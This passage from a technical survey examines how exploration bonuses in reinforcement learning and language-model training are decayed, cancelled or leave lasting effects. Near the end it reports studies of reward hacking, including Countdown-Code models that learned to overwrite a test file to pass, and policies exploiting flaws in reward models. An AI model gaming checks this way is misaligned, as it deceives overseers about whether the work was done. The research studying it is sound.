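A *performance-driven* weight depends on how well the agent performs its task. Bahrpeyma describes a system in which a teacher program adjusts the reward weights for a driving agent as the agent's ability changes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* mentions EIPO, a method that lowers the weight of a curiosity bonus when exploration is unnecessary and raises it again when the agent needs to explore. Neither method has a proof that it leaves the optimum unchanged, and a weight that can rise again may still be above zero when training ends. None of the performance-driven bonuses in Bahrpeyma's comparison has such a proof either, although the theory doesn't rule one out.

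### How low the weight has to go

Lowering the bonus's weight can leave the optimal policy unchanged for a long time and then change it abruptly. In the loop example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 or shuttle between two states and collect a bonus, and looping is optimal whenever the weighted bonus exceeds about 0.02. If the bonus starts at 0.5, looping remains optimal until the weight falls below 0.04. A linear schedule over 1,000 episodes reaches that threshold at about episode 960, so the agent has only the last 40 episodes of the decay to learn a different behaviour. An exponential schedule that removes 1 per cent per episode reaches it after 321 episodes, although its weight never reaches zero.

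In any task with finitely many states and actions, a small enough positive weight on the bonus is harmless. The best fixed rule beats every worse one by some margin, so the bonus can only break ties between equally good rules. But designers seldom know the margin, so they can't tell when the weight has become small enough.

With a KL penalty, the optimum moves gradually as the bonus decays. In the earlier example, two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, β is 0.05 and the worse response gets a bonus of 0.2. The optimal policy chooses the better response with probability 12 per cent at full bonus weight, 50 per cent at half weight, 83 per cent at a tenth and 88 per cent at zero. A schedule that stops slightly above zero therefore leaves a language model's optimum slightly shifted.

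### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues, who found the error in the 2015 conversion method, proposed a simpler alternative called *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The weight in episode e is

$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_e = \max\!\left(0,\; w_{e-1} - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

With C = 100, the weight is 1 in the first episode, 0.99 in the second, and zero from episode 101 onwards.

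PIES never adds the bonus to the reward. The agent keeps two tables. One holds ordinary Q-values, which it learns from the base reward alone, and the other holds the long-run value of the bonus, here called A(s, a). When the agent acts greedily, it chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + w_e\,A(s,a).$$

The bonus affects which actions the agent tries but never enters the rewards from which it learns Q, so the agent has no bonus to unlearn when the weight reaches zero. An agent with a single table, trained on the base reward plus the weighted bonus, would still have old bonuses in its Q-values at that point. DeRL separates exploration from the task more completely by training a different policy for each.

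PIES found the optimal policy on the four-cell grid that had exposed the flaw in the earlier method, even when the advice rewarded moving away from the goal. Good advice sped up learning slightly on that grid, and more clearly on the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task.

Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid they used C = 5 for bad advice, so its influence ended after five episodes, and C = 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises PIES because a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and drop good advice too early. In Montezuma's Revenge, PIES did no better than a curiosity bonus without decay.

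### What follows once the weight is zero

When the bonus weight is zero, the shaped reward equals the base reward, so both have the same optimal policies. This holds for any bonus and any agent. Whether the agent then finds one of those policies depends on how it learns.

By the standard convergence theorem, Q-learning with a table approaches the true optimal values from any starting estimates, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly. A finite period of training with a bonus only changes the estimates from which the rest of training starts, so it can't affect the eventual result. Sarsa, the algorithm in the PIES experiments, learns the value of the policy it is following, so its random exploration must also fade away for it to reach the optimum.

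Similar results exist for influences that fade without reaching zero. Bahrpeyma cites a method by Marom and Rosman that starts with beliefs about the rewards and gives them less weight as real rewards arrive. Under suitable conditions, Q-learning with this method still converges to the original optimum.

The conditions are hard to meet. If exploration ends too early, the agent may never retry actions it wrongly abandoned while the bonus was on. On the four-cell grid, for example, the rate of random actions also fell to zero during training. A designer who decays the bonus therefore has to coordinate its schedule with the exploration schedule.

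Convergence can also be slow. Suppose an agent estimates an action's value in a one-step task by averaging all the rewards it has received for that action. If the first 1,000 rewards each included a bonus of 1, the agent needs another 9,000 rewards without the bonus before the error falls to 0.1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the error falls below 0.1 after 22 updates without the bonus, but random rewards then keep the estimate fluctuating.

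A language model cannot meet the exploration condition because it has so many possible responses that it will never try most of them even once. Training must generalise from a tiny sample, so the theorem for tabular methods does not apply.

Pham, Vaze and Chin use a bonus for actions that are common in high-scoring episodes, and reduce its weight linearly to zero. They write in their proposition on decay that this removes the bonus from the reward, but does not undo earlier updates or produce the parameters of an agent trained independently without the bonus.

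For example, suppose two actions earn the same base reward, and the bonus has trained a policy to choose one of them 90 per cent of the time. Once the bonus is gone, training does not systematically change the probabilities, because the actions earn equal rewards. The policy is optimal, as the theorem guarantees, but it still differs from what a control run would probably have produced. Adding a KL penalty helps because it makes the optimum unique. With equal rewards, the two probabilities should return to their ratio under the reference policy, if training continues for long enough and the reference policy never had the bonus.

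### Bonuses that shrink with experience

Under a clock-driven schedule, the bonus fades as fast for an action the agent has never tried as for one it has tried a thousand times. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, avoid this by tying each action's bonus to how often the agent has tried it. They start from an existing algorithm, UCBVI, which estimates from past experience where each action leads, then plans as if every action earned a bonus, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often.

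Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also uses a designer's guess Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state. The bonus for taking action a in state s is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\tilde V(s)}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried that action there. The algorithm also limits its estimate of a state's value to cṼ(s). The factor c must be large enough that no state's true optimal value exceeds this limit.

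Gupta and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. Without guidance, the agent has to search both halves. If the guess caps the value of every state in the left half at 0.2, and the agent has already found a route on the right worth 0.5, it has no reason to explore the left half further.

The guarantee limits *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the optimum over T episodes. With high probability, regret is at most a term that grows with log T plus the usual UCBVI bound, which grows with √T but now depends only on the states that the guess could not rule out. The average regret per episode therefore tends to zero as T grows. The bound holds because, with high probability, the estimates including the bonus never fall below the true optimal values. The bonus for an action shrinks only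 as evidence about that action accumulates, so the agent won't permanently abandon a good action after a few unlucky results.

If Ṽ(s) were simply added to the reward, a state with a mistaken guess of 0.5 would yield an extra 0.5 on every visit, however much the agent had learned about it. Under UCBVI-Shaped, ignoring a cap on early bonuses, the main term of the bonus after 10,000 tries is a hundredth of its value after the first, so a guess that is too high matters less and less. A guess that is too low is more dangerous, because the limit can then rule out the best route.

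The theory also permits very slow decay. With 100 state–action pairs, a 5 per cent failure probability, c = 1 and the same guess everywhere, the published formula keeps the bonus at its maximum for about the first 700 tries of each action. The method requires a finite set of states that it can count, so it is hard to apply to text.

Lidayan and colleagues prove a result for bonuses that need no counts for individual actions. Their potential φ depends on the agent's whole history h, which means everything it has observed during training. The bonus is

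$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

In one of their examples, the potential φ is the number of different states the agent has visited so far, in a grid where every episode lasts 50 steps. This potential never decreases, and it is bounded because the grid is finite. According to Bahrpeyma's summary of the theorem, if a potential has both properties, then for any tolerance ε > 0 there is a point in training after which the optimal policy under the shaped reward earns a base return within ε of the best possible.

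The agent can raise the potential by only a limited amount over all of training. In an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to γᴺφ_end − φ_start. Since the potential never falls, every policy receives at least (γᴺ − 1)φ_start, and it can receive more only by raising the potential. If φ runs from 0 to 1, fewer than 100 episodes can raise it by more than 0.01. After the last such episode, no policy can receive more than 0.01 above that minimum, so a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward has a base return within 0.01 of the best.

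The theorem does not establish when that point comes, so an agent might find the last new state in its thousandth episode or its millionth. The argument also requires episodes of a fixed length, because otherwise the amount that every policy receives would depend on how soon the agent ended the episode. The ceiling must also be low enough to matter in practice. A count of different images has no useful ceiling if the agent can watch a noisy television, so the designer would have to impose one.

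### When the influence does not fall with the weight

A prediction-error bonus does not fade where outcomes are random, as in the noisy television problem. If a state displays a fair coin toss as 0 or 1 and the bonus is the squared prediction error, the bonus is still 0.25 after a million visits. With γ = 0.99, watching the coin forever is worth 25, far more than a goal reward of 1. If the weight on the bonus decays with time, watching the coin becomes worth less than the goal once the weight falls below 0.04. A designer who uses a prediction-error bonus should therefore not rely on experience alone to remove it.

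*Reward whitening*, the rescaling step in CD-RLHF, can also keep a shrinking bonus large. Sun and colleagues apply it before they multiply the curiosity bonus by its weight. If four raw bonuses are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all four shrink to a tenth of their size, the result is the same. The whitened bonuses change only if the relative sizes of the raw bonuses change, such as when the bonus for one kind of token shrinks faster than the rest.

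The formula printed in the paper has a stronger effect because it divides by the *square* of the standard deviation. The four bonuses then become −12, −4, 4 and 12, and when the raw values shrink to a tenth, the whitened ones grow tenfold. This may be a misprint. Sun and colleagues report that the curiosity reward was much larger than the reward model's score, which division by a small variance could cause, but this doesn't prove that they used the printed formula. Under either formula, the bonus does not fade in the reward that the model receives. Lowering the weight would still reduce the bonus in CD-RLHF because the weight is applied after whitening, whereas a weight applied before whitening would cancel out.

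A similar cancellation can occur in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

R_i is the total reward of answer i. If all the answers have the same base score r, then R_i = r + w·b_i. The score r disappears when the mean is subtracted, and w appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

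$$A_i = \frac{w\,(b_i - \bar b)}{w\,\text{std}(b)} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\text{std}(b)}.$$

The weight cancels as long as it is above zero. The following advantages are for four answers with bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using the standard deviation that divides by the number of answers:

| Base scores | Weight 1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
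| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.87, 1.12, −1.12, −0.87 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 |

Lowering the weight works as intended only when the base scores differ. When they are equal, the bonus alone determines the update, with the same strength at both weights. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant is 0.0001, the advantages in the first row do not halve until the weight falls to about 0.0009.

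Groups with equal scores become common when a model has mastered most of its training problems. If each answer is either right or wrong and the model is right 90 per cent of the time, all eight answers in a group get the same score in 43 per cent of groups. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the share rises to 92 per cent. So the cancellation is most frequent late in training, when the weight is meant to be low. Without a bonus, groups with equal scores would have advantages of zero.

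This matters for recent methods that anneal a bonus, or lower it gradually during training. In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) train models on maths problems with a method called ICPO. For each problem, the model writes some answers normally and one after seeing a worked example of another problem. If that last answer is correct, it replaces one of the normal answers in the group of eight. One variant also gives the replacement answer a bonus of 1 − t/T, where t is the current training step and T the total number of steps. Wrong answers never get this bonus, so they can't score higher than correct ones.

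Suppose four of the eight answers are correct, including the one with the bonus. At the start of training, that answer has an advantage of 1.98 and the other correct answers have 0.54 each. Both values approach 1.00 as the bonus falls to zero, as intended. If all eight answers are correct, the answer with the bonus has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. These values stay the same as the linear schedule lowers the bonus, until it is exactly zero or small enough for the constant in the denominator to matter, so the bonus's effect on these problems disappears nearly all at once instead of gradually.

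Huang and colleagues report that ICPO raised average benchmark scores by up to 4.1 points over ordinary GRPO. That figure measures the effect of the whole method, not of the annealed bonus alone.

A learned reward model's scores are rarely exactly equal, so the cancellation is usually partial. The bonus's influence then depends on how its weighted spread compares with the spread of the base scores. If the weight halves while the agent's answers become so similar that the spread of their scores also halves, the bonus has as much influence as before. Normalising the base reward and the bonus separately, then multiplying the bonus by its weight, avoids this. Bahrpeyma recommends logging the two components separately where the size of the bonus matters.

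### Decaying a potential-based bonus

A potential-based bonus does not shift the optimum, so there is no need to decay it for safety. A designer might still do so to simplify the last stage of training. If the weight changes within an episode, each potential then has to be paired with the weight of its own time step:

$$\gamma\,w_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - w_t\,\Phi(s_t).$$

If we instead multiply the whole bonus by the current weight, each visit leaves a remainder proportional to (w_{t−1} − w_t)Φ(s_t). The agent therefore earns a small reward for visiting high-potential states while the weight is falling.

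Suppose states A, B and C and the goal have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0, and γ = 0.99. The agent goes from A through B and C to the goal while the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to zero. Multiplying the whole bonus by the current weight gives rewards of 0.99, 0.49 and 0, with a discounted total of about 1.48. If the agent instead goes back from B to A, the total is about 0.50, so the bonus favours the route through C. Correct pairing multiplies each potential by the weight at its own time step. The rewards on the first route are then 0.495, −0.5 and 0, and the discounted total is zero on both routes.

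The error is small when the decay is slow, because its total over an episode cannot exceed the largest potential multiplied by the drop in the weight during that episode. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million steps and an episode lasts 100 steps, the error is at most 0.0001 times the largest potential. A sudden drop in the middle of an episode can cause a much larger error. In language-model training, developers can avoid this error by using the same weight for every token in a response.

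According to Bahrpeyma, correct pairing makes a clock-driven schedule compatible with the exact guarantee, but none of the clock-driven methods in the survey's comparison uses it. If the weight depends on the agent's performance, the guarantee has the same limits as it does for potentials that depend on the agent's networks.

Even correct pairing doesn't make the removal free for an agent that has already learned its values. Suppose a table has converged with the bonus on, so that its entries are Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and the designer then switches the bonus off between episodes. The actions are still in the right order within each state. But if moves have predictable results, the next correction to each entry is proportional to

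$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\Phi(s'),$$

which is exactly the old bonus with its sign reversed. For a while, the updates therefore push the agent away from the states that the potential had recommended, until the table has adjusted. Adding Φ(s) back to every entry when the bonus ends avoids this, as does leaving the bonus on.

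## What can remain after the bonus reaches zero

When a bonus reaches zero, the agent still has the policy that the bonus produced. The agent may change too slowly to leave that policy before training ends, or it may no longer sample the better behaviour. The effects of old bonuses can also remain in the reference policy, stored experience, value estimates, optimiser state and preference data, and lowering the bonus weight does not remove them.

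### How long recovery takes

Consider a policy that chooses between two actions, one of which earns Δ more reward than the other. The policy has one adjustable number for each action, θ₁ for the better and θ₂ for the worse, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}.$$

Here p is the probability of the better action. The expected reward is pΔ plus a constant, and its exact gradient is

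$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_1} = \Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_2} = -\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely, 0.09 when p is 0.1 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. So for the same reward gap, training restores the better action more slowly if that action has become rarer.

To find the recovery time, let z = θ₁ − θ₂, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With step size η, each step raises z by 2ηΔp(1 − p). Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z), the number of steps needed to bring z from −z₀ up to zero, where p is 50 per cent, is approximately

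$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta\Delta}\int_{-z_0}^{0}\big(2+e^{z}+e^{-z}\big)\,dz = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\ln O + \frac{1}{2}\Big(O-\frac{1}{O}\Big)\right].$$

O = e^(z₀) is the starting odds against the better action. If ηΔ is 0.01, recovery takes about 660 steps when that action's starting probability p is 0.1, about 5,400 when p is 0.01, and about 50,600 when p is 0.001. When the action starts out rare, recovery time is roughly proportional to O.

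The same formula gives the time a bonus takes to push the better action's probability, p, down from 50 per cent, with Δ replaced by the worse action's net advantage while the bonus is on. If that advantage is ten times the true gap, p falls to 0.001 in about 5,060 steps, and the base reward then takes ten times as many to bring it back to 50 per cent. A run that spends half its steps with a strong bonus and half without one can therefore end with p still far below 50 per cent.

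A KL penalty speeds this up because its pull grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose Δ = 0.1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.05, and the reference policy gives both actions equal probability. The return from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 then takes about 13,200 steps, compared with 50,600 without the penalty. An optimiser that rescales small gradients can also speed it up, but in a network that trains on many prompts at once, the other prompts largely determine how much the gradients are rescaled.

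### Behaviour that training never samples

These times assume that the trainer knows the exact gradient. In practice, it estimates the gradient from samples, and an action that never appears in them contributes nothing to the estimate. If each run visits a prompt 20 times and samples eight responses per visit, about 85 per cent of runs will never sample a response that has probability 0.001.

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare, better response among tied ones, however small the difference in reward, but a group whose responses all tie produces no update.

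Some training systems also skip such groups. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on long training runs for a small reasoning model, describes a filter that drops prompts on which the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. The filter saves computation, but if a bonus has made the model stop producing correct answers to a problem, the filter will usually drop that problem whenever it comes up.

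In a language model, unlike the two-action policy, learning on one prompt changes the responses to others. A model that relearns careful reasoning on problems where it still sometimes succeeds may therefore recover it on problems where it never succeeds. The exact-gradient formula cannot predict how much this helps, which depends on how similar the problems are.

### When the bonus-trained model becomes the reference

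With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, the objective without a bonus has a single optimum, so a model that trains for long enough after the bonus reaches zero will return to it. If the reference policy changes, this return is no longer guaranteed.

Developers have good reasons to change the reference policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty eventually dominates the objective. NVIDIA's team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such resets also led summarisation models to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

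Suppose the first round of training uses a bonus with total B(y) for each response y, and reaches its optimum:

$$\pi_1(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)+B(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The developer then removes the bonus, makes π₁ the new reference and trains to the optimum again:

$$\pi_2(y) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2r(y)+B(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

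The second round has no bonus in its reward, but its optimum still contains B.

In the earlier two-response example, the better response scores 0.1 higher, but the worse one's bonus of 0.2 leaves the better one with a probability of 12 per cent after the first round. After the second round, the better response's total reward advantage of 2 × 0.1 cancels the old bonus of 0.2, so each response has a probability of 50 per cent. Without the bonus, the better response would have reached 98 per cent.

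After n rounds, with a reset before each new one and a bonus only in the first, the exponent is (nr + B)/β. The better response's optimal probability then changes as follows:

| Round | Bonus in round 1 only | Never a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.97% |

In this example, the bonus sets training back by exactly two rounds. The exponent can also be written as (r + B/n)/(β/n), which shows that the bonus shrinks relative to the reward with each round. Without a bonus, this matches Ackermann and colleagues' result that n rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with the original reference and a penalty of β/n. But B stays in the exponent however many rounds follow, so the odds of the worse response remain e⁴, or about 55, times what they would have been without the bonus.

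Dilution does not remove a preference between responses with equal rewards. If two responses both score 1.0 and one of them once earned a bonus of 0.2, later rounds of training do not favour either. The response that earned the bonus stays at 98 per cent in every round, compared with 50 per cent in a control run. A bonus for a tone or format that does not affect the reward model's score could therefore leave a permanent habit that would not show up as a lower score.

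Returning to the original reference removes B from the optimum, and the better response's probability goes back to 88 per cent regardless of which policy training starts from. A developer who wants the benefits of a reset can also turn the bonus off, let the policy recover under the old reference, and only then take the snapshot, which will no longer contain B. Both approaches need enough training to complete the recovery, and a snapshot taken before then will preserve whatever distortion is left.

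A developer may want an effect to last. In its fourth and fifth runs, *Scaling Up RL* added a penalty for responses that did not end properly, because the model had begun to repeat its answers without stopping. It then reset the reference in the sixth and seventh runs. Even if the team had dropped the penalty by then, the new references would still have favoured responses that end properly.

### Stored experience

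An agent's *replay buffer* stores its past moves. If the buffer records each move's reward as the sum of the base reward and the weighted bonus, old moves keep their bonuses after the weight reaches zero. A buffer that holds the latest million moves takes another million moves to clear them. Bahrpeyma describes such a stored reward as an artefact of the moment of collection. Storing the two components separately solves the problem, because the trainer can add them with the current weight each time it uses a move.

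The recorded moves still reflect where the bonus sent the agent, but this need not be harmful. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) let one agent explore with a bonus, then trained a second from scratch on all the first agent's data, using only the task reward. In their illustration, the agent has examples of a long route to a goal that passes over a wall, while the best route goes under it. The goal is worth 1, and the visit-count bonus has a coefficient of 5. The bonus led the first agent to explore widely enough to find the way under the wall, but the best policy for the task reward and bonus combined did not seek the goal. The second agent learned the best route from the same data.

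The method also worked on two simulated walking and running tasks with sparse rewards. Agents with an RND bonus reached the goal in 18 and 37 per cent of attempts on the two tasks, and agents retrained on the task reward reached it in 48 and 98 per cent. Retraining also used successful moves more often than would happen by chance, which may account for some of the gain.

To test whether a fresh network alone explained the improvement, Mark and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on the same data with the bonus left in the reward. These did much worse than the agents trained on the task reward alone, so removing the bonus also mattered. The exploring agents still had their bonus at the end. On the two tasks where the researchers tracked it, the bonus never fell to zero, and on one it rose. The experiment therefore measures the harm done by an active bonus better than it measures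 effects that remain after the bonus is gone. It does show that data collected under a bonus can be used to train a good policy.

Retraining takes extra computation, and the new agent cannot test what it learns by acting. Mark and colleagues needed a cautious algorithm that avoids overrating actions absent from the data. When they used a standard one, its value estimates exploded and it learned no useful policy.

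### Value estimates and the optimiser

Algorithms such as PPO train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each state. An action counts as good if it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted. If the critic was trained with the bonus, its predictions include past bonuses.

Suppose one state used to lead to bonuses worth 0.5 in total. Just after the bonus ends, the critic still includes that 0.5 in its estimate of the state's value, so an action that leads there looks better than it is. If each visit reduces the error by 1 per cent, the error takes about 230 visits to fall to 0.05. This distortion arises because the trainer uses the critic's prediction in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. Training methods that use the full return avoid it, and GRPO has no critic.

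Using separate critics for the base reward and the bonus also solves most of this problem, because the developer can discard the bonus critic when the bonus ends. But the two critics often share the lower layers of one network, so features that developed to predict the bonus may remain.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the network, also retains information from earlier training. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. With its usual settings, the first average loses 99 per cent of an old gradient's influence in about 44 steps, whereas the second takes about 4,600. Adam divides each update by the square root of the second average, so if gradients were ten times larger while the bonus was on, the first updates after its removal will be about a tenth of their normal size. Recovery is then slow for thousands of steps, when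 the agent has most to relearn. Resetting the optimiser when the bonus ends avoids this slowdown, and NVIDIA's team did so at each of its hard resets.

### Preference data and the reward model

Projects that collect comparisons in several rounds often keep the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this practice in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model over four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the larger model compared each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Training it on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

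If one of four such rounds had used an exploration bonus, a quarter of the final comparisons would come from a policy that the bonus had shaped. Those comparisons would shift where the reward model is accurate, but the bonus wouldn't make their labels wrong, since a judge's preference between two responses doesn't depend on why the model wrote them. The result from Wolf and colleagues suggests that discarding these comparisons would often do more harm than good. If a developer records which policy produced each comparison, they can train a second reward model without that round and see whether the scores change.

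### Early training and the ability to learn

Bonuses usually carry the most weight early in training, and early experience can disproportionately influence neural networks. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated an extreme case of this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after collecting almost a million more data points.

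Another experiment tested whether an agent's poor performance came from its data or its networks. An agent performed poorly on the same task when it updated its networks nine times per step instead of the default once. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh networks, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent's data had been good enough, but its networks could no longer learn from them.

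Nikishin and colleagues then periodically reset part or all of the agent's networks, along with the optimiser's statistics, but kept the replay buffer. Average scores rose on both Atari games and simulated robot tasks. For one standard robot-control algorithm, the typical score rose from 501 to 656. The agents recovered quickly after each reset because the buffer still held their past experience, and emptying it as well badly hurt performance. On tasks where early overfitting was not a problem, resets made little difference to final scores.

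None of these agents had an exploration bonus, and a control run can have the same bias. A network that stops learning can preserve a leftover effect, though it does not create one by itself. If a bonus shaped the early behaviour and the network then becomes hard to change, removing the bonus comes too late to undo that behaviour.

Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn *loss of plasticity*, and they have not settled what causes it. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that recent work has moved from early overfitting to causes that are easier to measure, including units that no longer respond to any input, growing weights, and internal features that have become too similar to one another. A developer can measure all of these when the bonus ends. If the network shows such damage, training longer without the bonus may achieve little, and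 resetting some layers is more promising.

### Exploits that outlast their cause

A bonus for trying unusual things may also lead an agent to discover a flaw in the base reward. The base reward then reinforces exploiting that flaw, even after the bonus is removed.

Suppose an odd phrase makes the reward model overrate a response by one point, and the reference policy uses it once in a million responses. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy uses the phrase more than 99 per cent of the time, because the extra point multiplies its odds by e²⁰. A control run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the phrase. If a novelty bonus raises the phrase's frequency to one in a thousand, the agent will almost certainly find it, and the reward model will then reinforce it without the bonus. The agent that had the bonus ends up closer to the optimum of its base objective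 than the control, but further from what people want.

The natural response is to correct the reward model and continue training. Wolf and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether this works, because their reward models became more accurate from round to round. They compared starting each new round from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, and from a mixture of the latest policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from.

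Starting from the original model was the most reliable approach. Runs that continued from the latest policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that used the same data strategy but restarted from the original model improved each time. The researchers attribute this partly to falling entropy: the policy had become too predictable to find better responses. Mixing the weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

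These experiments had no exploration bonus, and they changed more than the starting policy. A degraded policy also generates the responses for the next set of comparisons, so its reward model may be trained on worse data. In the runs with mixed weights, the KL penalty measured distance from the new starting point rather than the original model, which is the reference reset described above. But the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so the reference probably had little influence. Slow recovery and loss of entropy are more likely explanations.

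A corrected reward model may also still have flaws that a policy can exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons by adding about 15,000 more that targeted known exploits. During training against the new reward model, scores on a separate evaluation again rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Bad behaviour after a correction can therefore be a new exploit rather than a leftover from earlier training, and a developer has to look at the responses to tell which.

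An exploit learned in training can mostly disappear when the prompt changes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models had to reach a target number by arithmetic, and a test file checked their answers. During training, the prompt told them they could pass by overwriting the check. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, learned to do this nearly every time. When the researchers removed that sentence from the prompt, the cheating almost vanished, with no further training.

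The models had learned to cheat when the prompt mentioned the loophole, and presumably still would if it did. Wolf and colleagues' policies had no such cue, so their faults appeared on ordinary prompts. This suggests that trainers could state the purpose of a bonus in the training prompt, for example by asking for an unusual answer whenever they reward novelty. Removing that request later might then remove most of the learned habit, although the loophole experiment did not test an exploration bonus.

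### A decayed bonus in Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* directly tests what happens when a bonus decays in a hard exploration task. In 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the weight of an RND bonus followed the PIES schedule, falling by 1/15,000 per training iteration and reaching zero exactly halfway through training. The researchers chose this rate to leave time both to explore with the bonus and to settle on a good policy without it.

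The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and did not recover in the second half. By the end they were doing worse than agents that kept a constant bonus, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

One possible explanation is that the bonus left a bias behind. The agents had spent half their training with a bonus that favours novelty, and their networks may have adapted to it too much to learn from the game's own rewards. The other possible explanation is that the agents still needed the bonus because it gave them something to learn from between the game's rare rewards. Without it, small errors could accumulate until the agents no longer reached those rewards.

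The timing makes the second explanation more likely for the drop itself. The score counts only the game's rewards, so an agent that just kept its old habits would have kept roughly its old score. Leftover bias can explain why an agent fails to improve after a bonus ends, but it less easily explains why the agent gets worse. Old bonuses in the value estimates are also an unlikely cause, because the agents estimated the value of the game's rewards separately from the value of the bonus. A variant that kept the bonus but corrected it held its score in the second half, which also suggests that the agents needed the incentive.

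The good early scores fit this explanation too. The researchers attribute them to the falling weight, since the starting value of 1 was probably too high. If so, the best weight for learning in this game was between zero and 1, and the schedule passed through it.

The failure to recover is harder to interpret because the agents were reaching rewards less often and so had fewer successes to learn from, which would have slowed relearning regardless of what caused the drop. Restoring a small bonus to the failed agents would help show whether they had lost an incentive they needed or whether the policy or its network had suffered lasting damage. A quick recovery would suggest a lost incentive, while continued failure would suggest lasting damage. If the agents did need the incentive, a longer phase without the bonus would not have helped, and a bonus that could safely stay on would have worked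 better.

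## Building a bonus that leaves the optimum in place

A designer who wants to keep a bonus on until the end of training needs a way other than decay to preserve the optimum. A bonus built from a hand-designed potential would work, but most curiosity and novelty bonuses come from neural networks and aren't potential-based. The designer can subtract such a bonus later in the episode, adjust it wherever it would change which action is best, or keep it out of the reward for the policy that will be deployed. Depending on the method, this requires short episodes, accurate value estimates or extra networks. In language-model training, subtracting the bonus later can also cancel it completely.

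### Repaying the bonus later

The simplest conversion is *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), which Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The agent receives its usual bonus F_t on every step except the last, where it receives a penalty that cancels all the earlier bonuses. For an episode of N steps, numbered from 0 to N − 1,

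$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{if } t < N-1,\\[4pt] -\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}} & \text{if } t = N-1.\end{cases}$$

A penalty that arrives k steps after the bonus counts for only γ^k as much in the return, so the penalty must grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay to cancel the bonus exactly.

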